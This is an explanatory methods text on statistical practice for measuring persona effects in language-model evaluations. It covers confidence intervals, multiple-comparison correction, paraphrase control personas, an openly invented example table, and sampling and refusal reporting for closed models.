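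The usual standard error for a proportion is most misleading when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. OLMo-2 shifted on none of 40 questions about red and blue, so the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 40) = 0, as if the true rate were known exactly. But if 7% of all such questions caused a shift, a random set of 40 would still include none of them about one time in 18.

Error bars also need a label. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post on the blog Stats for Evals, many AI companies publish error bars without explaining what they represent. A bar of one standard error each way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so readers who mistake it for a 95% interval will be overconfident.

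### Many attributes and null results

Testing many attributes produces false alarms. If none of 57 attributes had any effect, a 5% threshold would still flag almost three of them on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95% if the tests were independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 57 tests, each confidence interval has to extend 3.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

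Correcting for more comparisons makes real effects harder to detect, so it is better to choose a few main comparisons in advance and correct only for those. The report should state which comparisons the correction covers. Zhou and colleagues corrected across 7 pairs when testing whether separate gains helped, and across 42 transfers when testing whether borrowed gains did.

A null result needs a bound on the effect size, because "no significant difference" can mean either that there is almost no difference or that the experiment was unlikely to detect one. Separate gains had almost no measured advantage over shared scaling in OLMo-2 or Llama 3.1, but the intervals extend up to 0.96 points for OLMo-2 and 1.97 for Llama 3.1. The OLMo-2 result therefore rules out a one-point improvement, the reference size the researchers chose in advance, but the Llama 3.1 result doesn't rule out even the 1.28-point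 improvement that was significant in Qwen2.5.

### Thirty ways to say "helpful assistant"

Even a significant persona effect may be a reaction to wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, introduced a useful control for this. They gave seven tuned models 162 personas, from "woman" to "Fidel Castro", along with 30 control personas. The controls were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4, including "capable aide-de-camp" and "fruitful facilitator". They also ran every task without a persona.

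Differences among the control personas show how much answers vary when only the wording changes. Researchers should attribute an effect to a persona only if it exceeds this noise floor. The 162 ordinary personas produced more varied results than the controls in every model and dataset. In GPT-3.5, the best and worst ordinary personas were 38.6 percentage points apart on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The controls mostly stayed close to the results without a persona.

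On questionnaires about attitudes such as empathy and traditionalism, even the control personas differed significantly from one another in 35 of 49 combinations of model and attitude. A study that relied on statistical significance alone, without controls, could have reported such differences as persona effects.

Reports should use standard deviations to compare the spread of results in the set of 30 personas with the spread in the set of 162. The gap between the highest and lowest result grows with the number of personas, so it would be about 30% wider for 162 personas than for 30 even if every difference were noise.

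The floor also depends on the quality of the paraphrases. "Dependable underling" and "empowering backer" suggest different characters, which may set the floor too high. But all 30 paraphrases are close to the Assistant persona that tuned models adopt by default. If those models' answers are unusually stable near that persona, the floor will be too low for a risk-taker persona.

A better control for persona effects would be several paraphrases of the persona sentence, such as "You are comfortable taking financial risks" and "You don't mind putting your money at risk". "Helpful assistant" may also have no special status in a base model, and Luz de Araujo and Roth tested no base models. Each checkpoint needs its own measure of how much paraphrasing alone changes the output, because tuning can increase sensitivity to wording as well as to personas.

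### A sample table

The following table combines these elements. **All of its numbers are invented.** The attribute is risk appetite. The target questions are about investments, and the non-target questions are about choosing between a vivid and a muted colour. There are 60 questions of each kind, each asked in both answer orders. Effects compare risk-seeking with cautious American personas and are in log odds unless marked otherwise. The 95% intervals in parentheses come from resampling whole questions. Only one attribute is tested, so the results are not corrected for testing several.

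| | Base, plain text | SFT, plain text | DPO, plain text | DPO, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses vivid without a persona | 48% | 62% | 71% | 83% |
| Target effect | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.0) | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.9) | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.8) | 3.0 (2.5 to 3.5) |
| Leakage | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| Change in leakage from the column before | – | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
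| Leakage divided by target effect | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.65) | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.39) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.41) |
| Noise floor for leakage | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Interaction of risk appetite and country | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) |
| Same interaction in percentage points | 2.5 (−5 to 10) | 1.5 (−5 to 8) | −1.5 (−7 to 4) | −5.1 (−9 to −1) |
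| Invalid answers, risk-seeking and cautious | 6% and 6% | 3% and 3% | 1% and 1% | 9% and 2% |

The first row helps distinguish a general preference from a persona effect. Tuning made the model choose vivid colours more often even without a persona, and anyone who tested only the risk-seeking persona would have mistaken this for leakage. The row also suggests a possible ceiling effect in the last column.

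That warning applies to the interaction with country, which is significantly negative in percentage points in the chat format. In log odds, the interaction is 0.1 throughout and its interval always includes zero. The rising baseline accounts for the contrast, so a reader can reject the claim that tuning taught the model to combine risk appetite and country in a new way. However, the log-odds intervals extend to 0.4 or 0.5, so they don't rule out a modest interaction.

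A model that ignores personas would also show low leakage, but the target effect rules that out here. The ratio of leakage to target effect shows whether the two grew together. DPO multiplied both by 1.5 and left the ratio at 0.25, as expected if they scale together. SFT doubled the target effect and barely changed leakage, which suggests that the model became more selective. But the ratio's intervals overlap, and a firm claim of greater selectivity would require a paired interval for the change in the ratio.

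The table already has such an interval for the change in leakage. It shows that leakage rose at the DPO stage and that any rise at the SFT stage was probably no larger than 0.3. The noise-floor row gives the 95th percentile of shifts between paraphrases of the same persona. Leakage is at least twice the floor in every column, so it is unlikely to be due to the wording of one sentence.

Invalid answers matter most in the last column, where the risk-seeking persona has many more of them than the cautious one. Suppose the risk-seeking persona chose vivid in 89% of its valid answers and the cautious persona in 77%. In the worst case for leakage, where every invalid risk-seeking answer would have been muted and every invalid cautious one vivid, the shares would be 81% and 77%. Invalid answers could therefore account for much of the leakage, but not all of it.

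The format labels keep readers from attributing an effect of the template to training. The last two columns use the same weights, so the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 comes from the chat format. A complete table would also include the no-persona baseline for the investment questions and either results for the base model with the chat template or a note that it gave too few valid answers to measure. The exact prompts would go in an appendix.

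### Closed models

Many commercial models have no public base version, so researchers can't report a gain or change from the base model or say what instruction tuning did to persona effects. They can still fill in the rest of the column for the finished model, including leakage, its ratio to the target effect, the noise floor and interactions between attributes. Two releases of the same product can each have a column, but the difference between them combines the effects of every change the company made.

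Results from another model can't replace missing measurements. When Zhou and colleagues predicted one tuned model's persona effects from another's, using a single multiplier to adjust the overall strength, the median Q² was only 0.47, compared with at least 0.62 when they predicted from the model's own base version. The one exception was Llama 3.1, for which Tülu 3's effects were a better predictor than those of the base model they share.

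Sampling 20 answers per question, as Ren and colleagues did for their eight closed models, is enough to estimate an average over many questions but too few to count how many individual questions shifted. If two personas each have a 50% chance of choosing vivid, their shares in 20 answers will still differ by more than 0.15, the threshold used for the open models, about 27% of the time.

Sampling can also produce infinite log odds, for example when all 20 of 20 answers are vivid. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, but this caps the estimate from 20 answers at ln(20.5 / 0.5) ≈ 3.7. A report on a closed model should therefore give the raw counts as well. Lowering the temperature is not a good way to reduce the noise. It changes the behaviour under study, and in one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero tripled the variation between questions.

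A results table should have a separate row for refusals under each wording of the persona. On the attitude questionnaires, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse when the persona was a "black person" as when it was an "african american person". The share of answers left to analyze would therefore depend on which label a study used.
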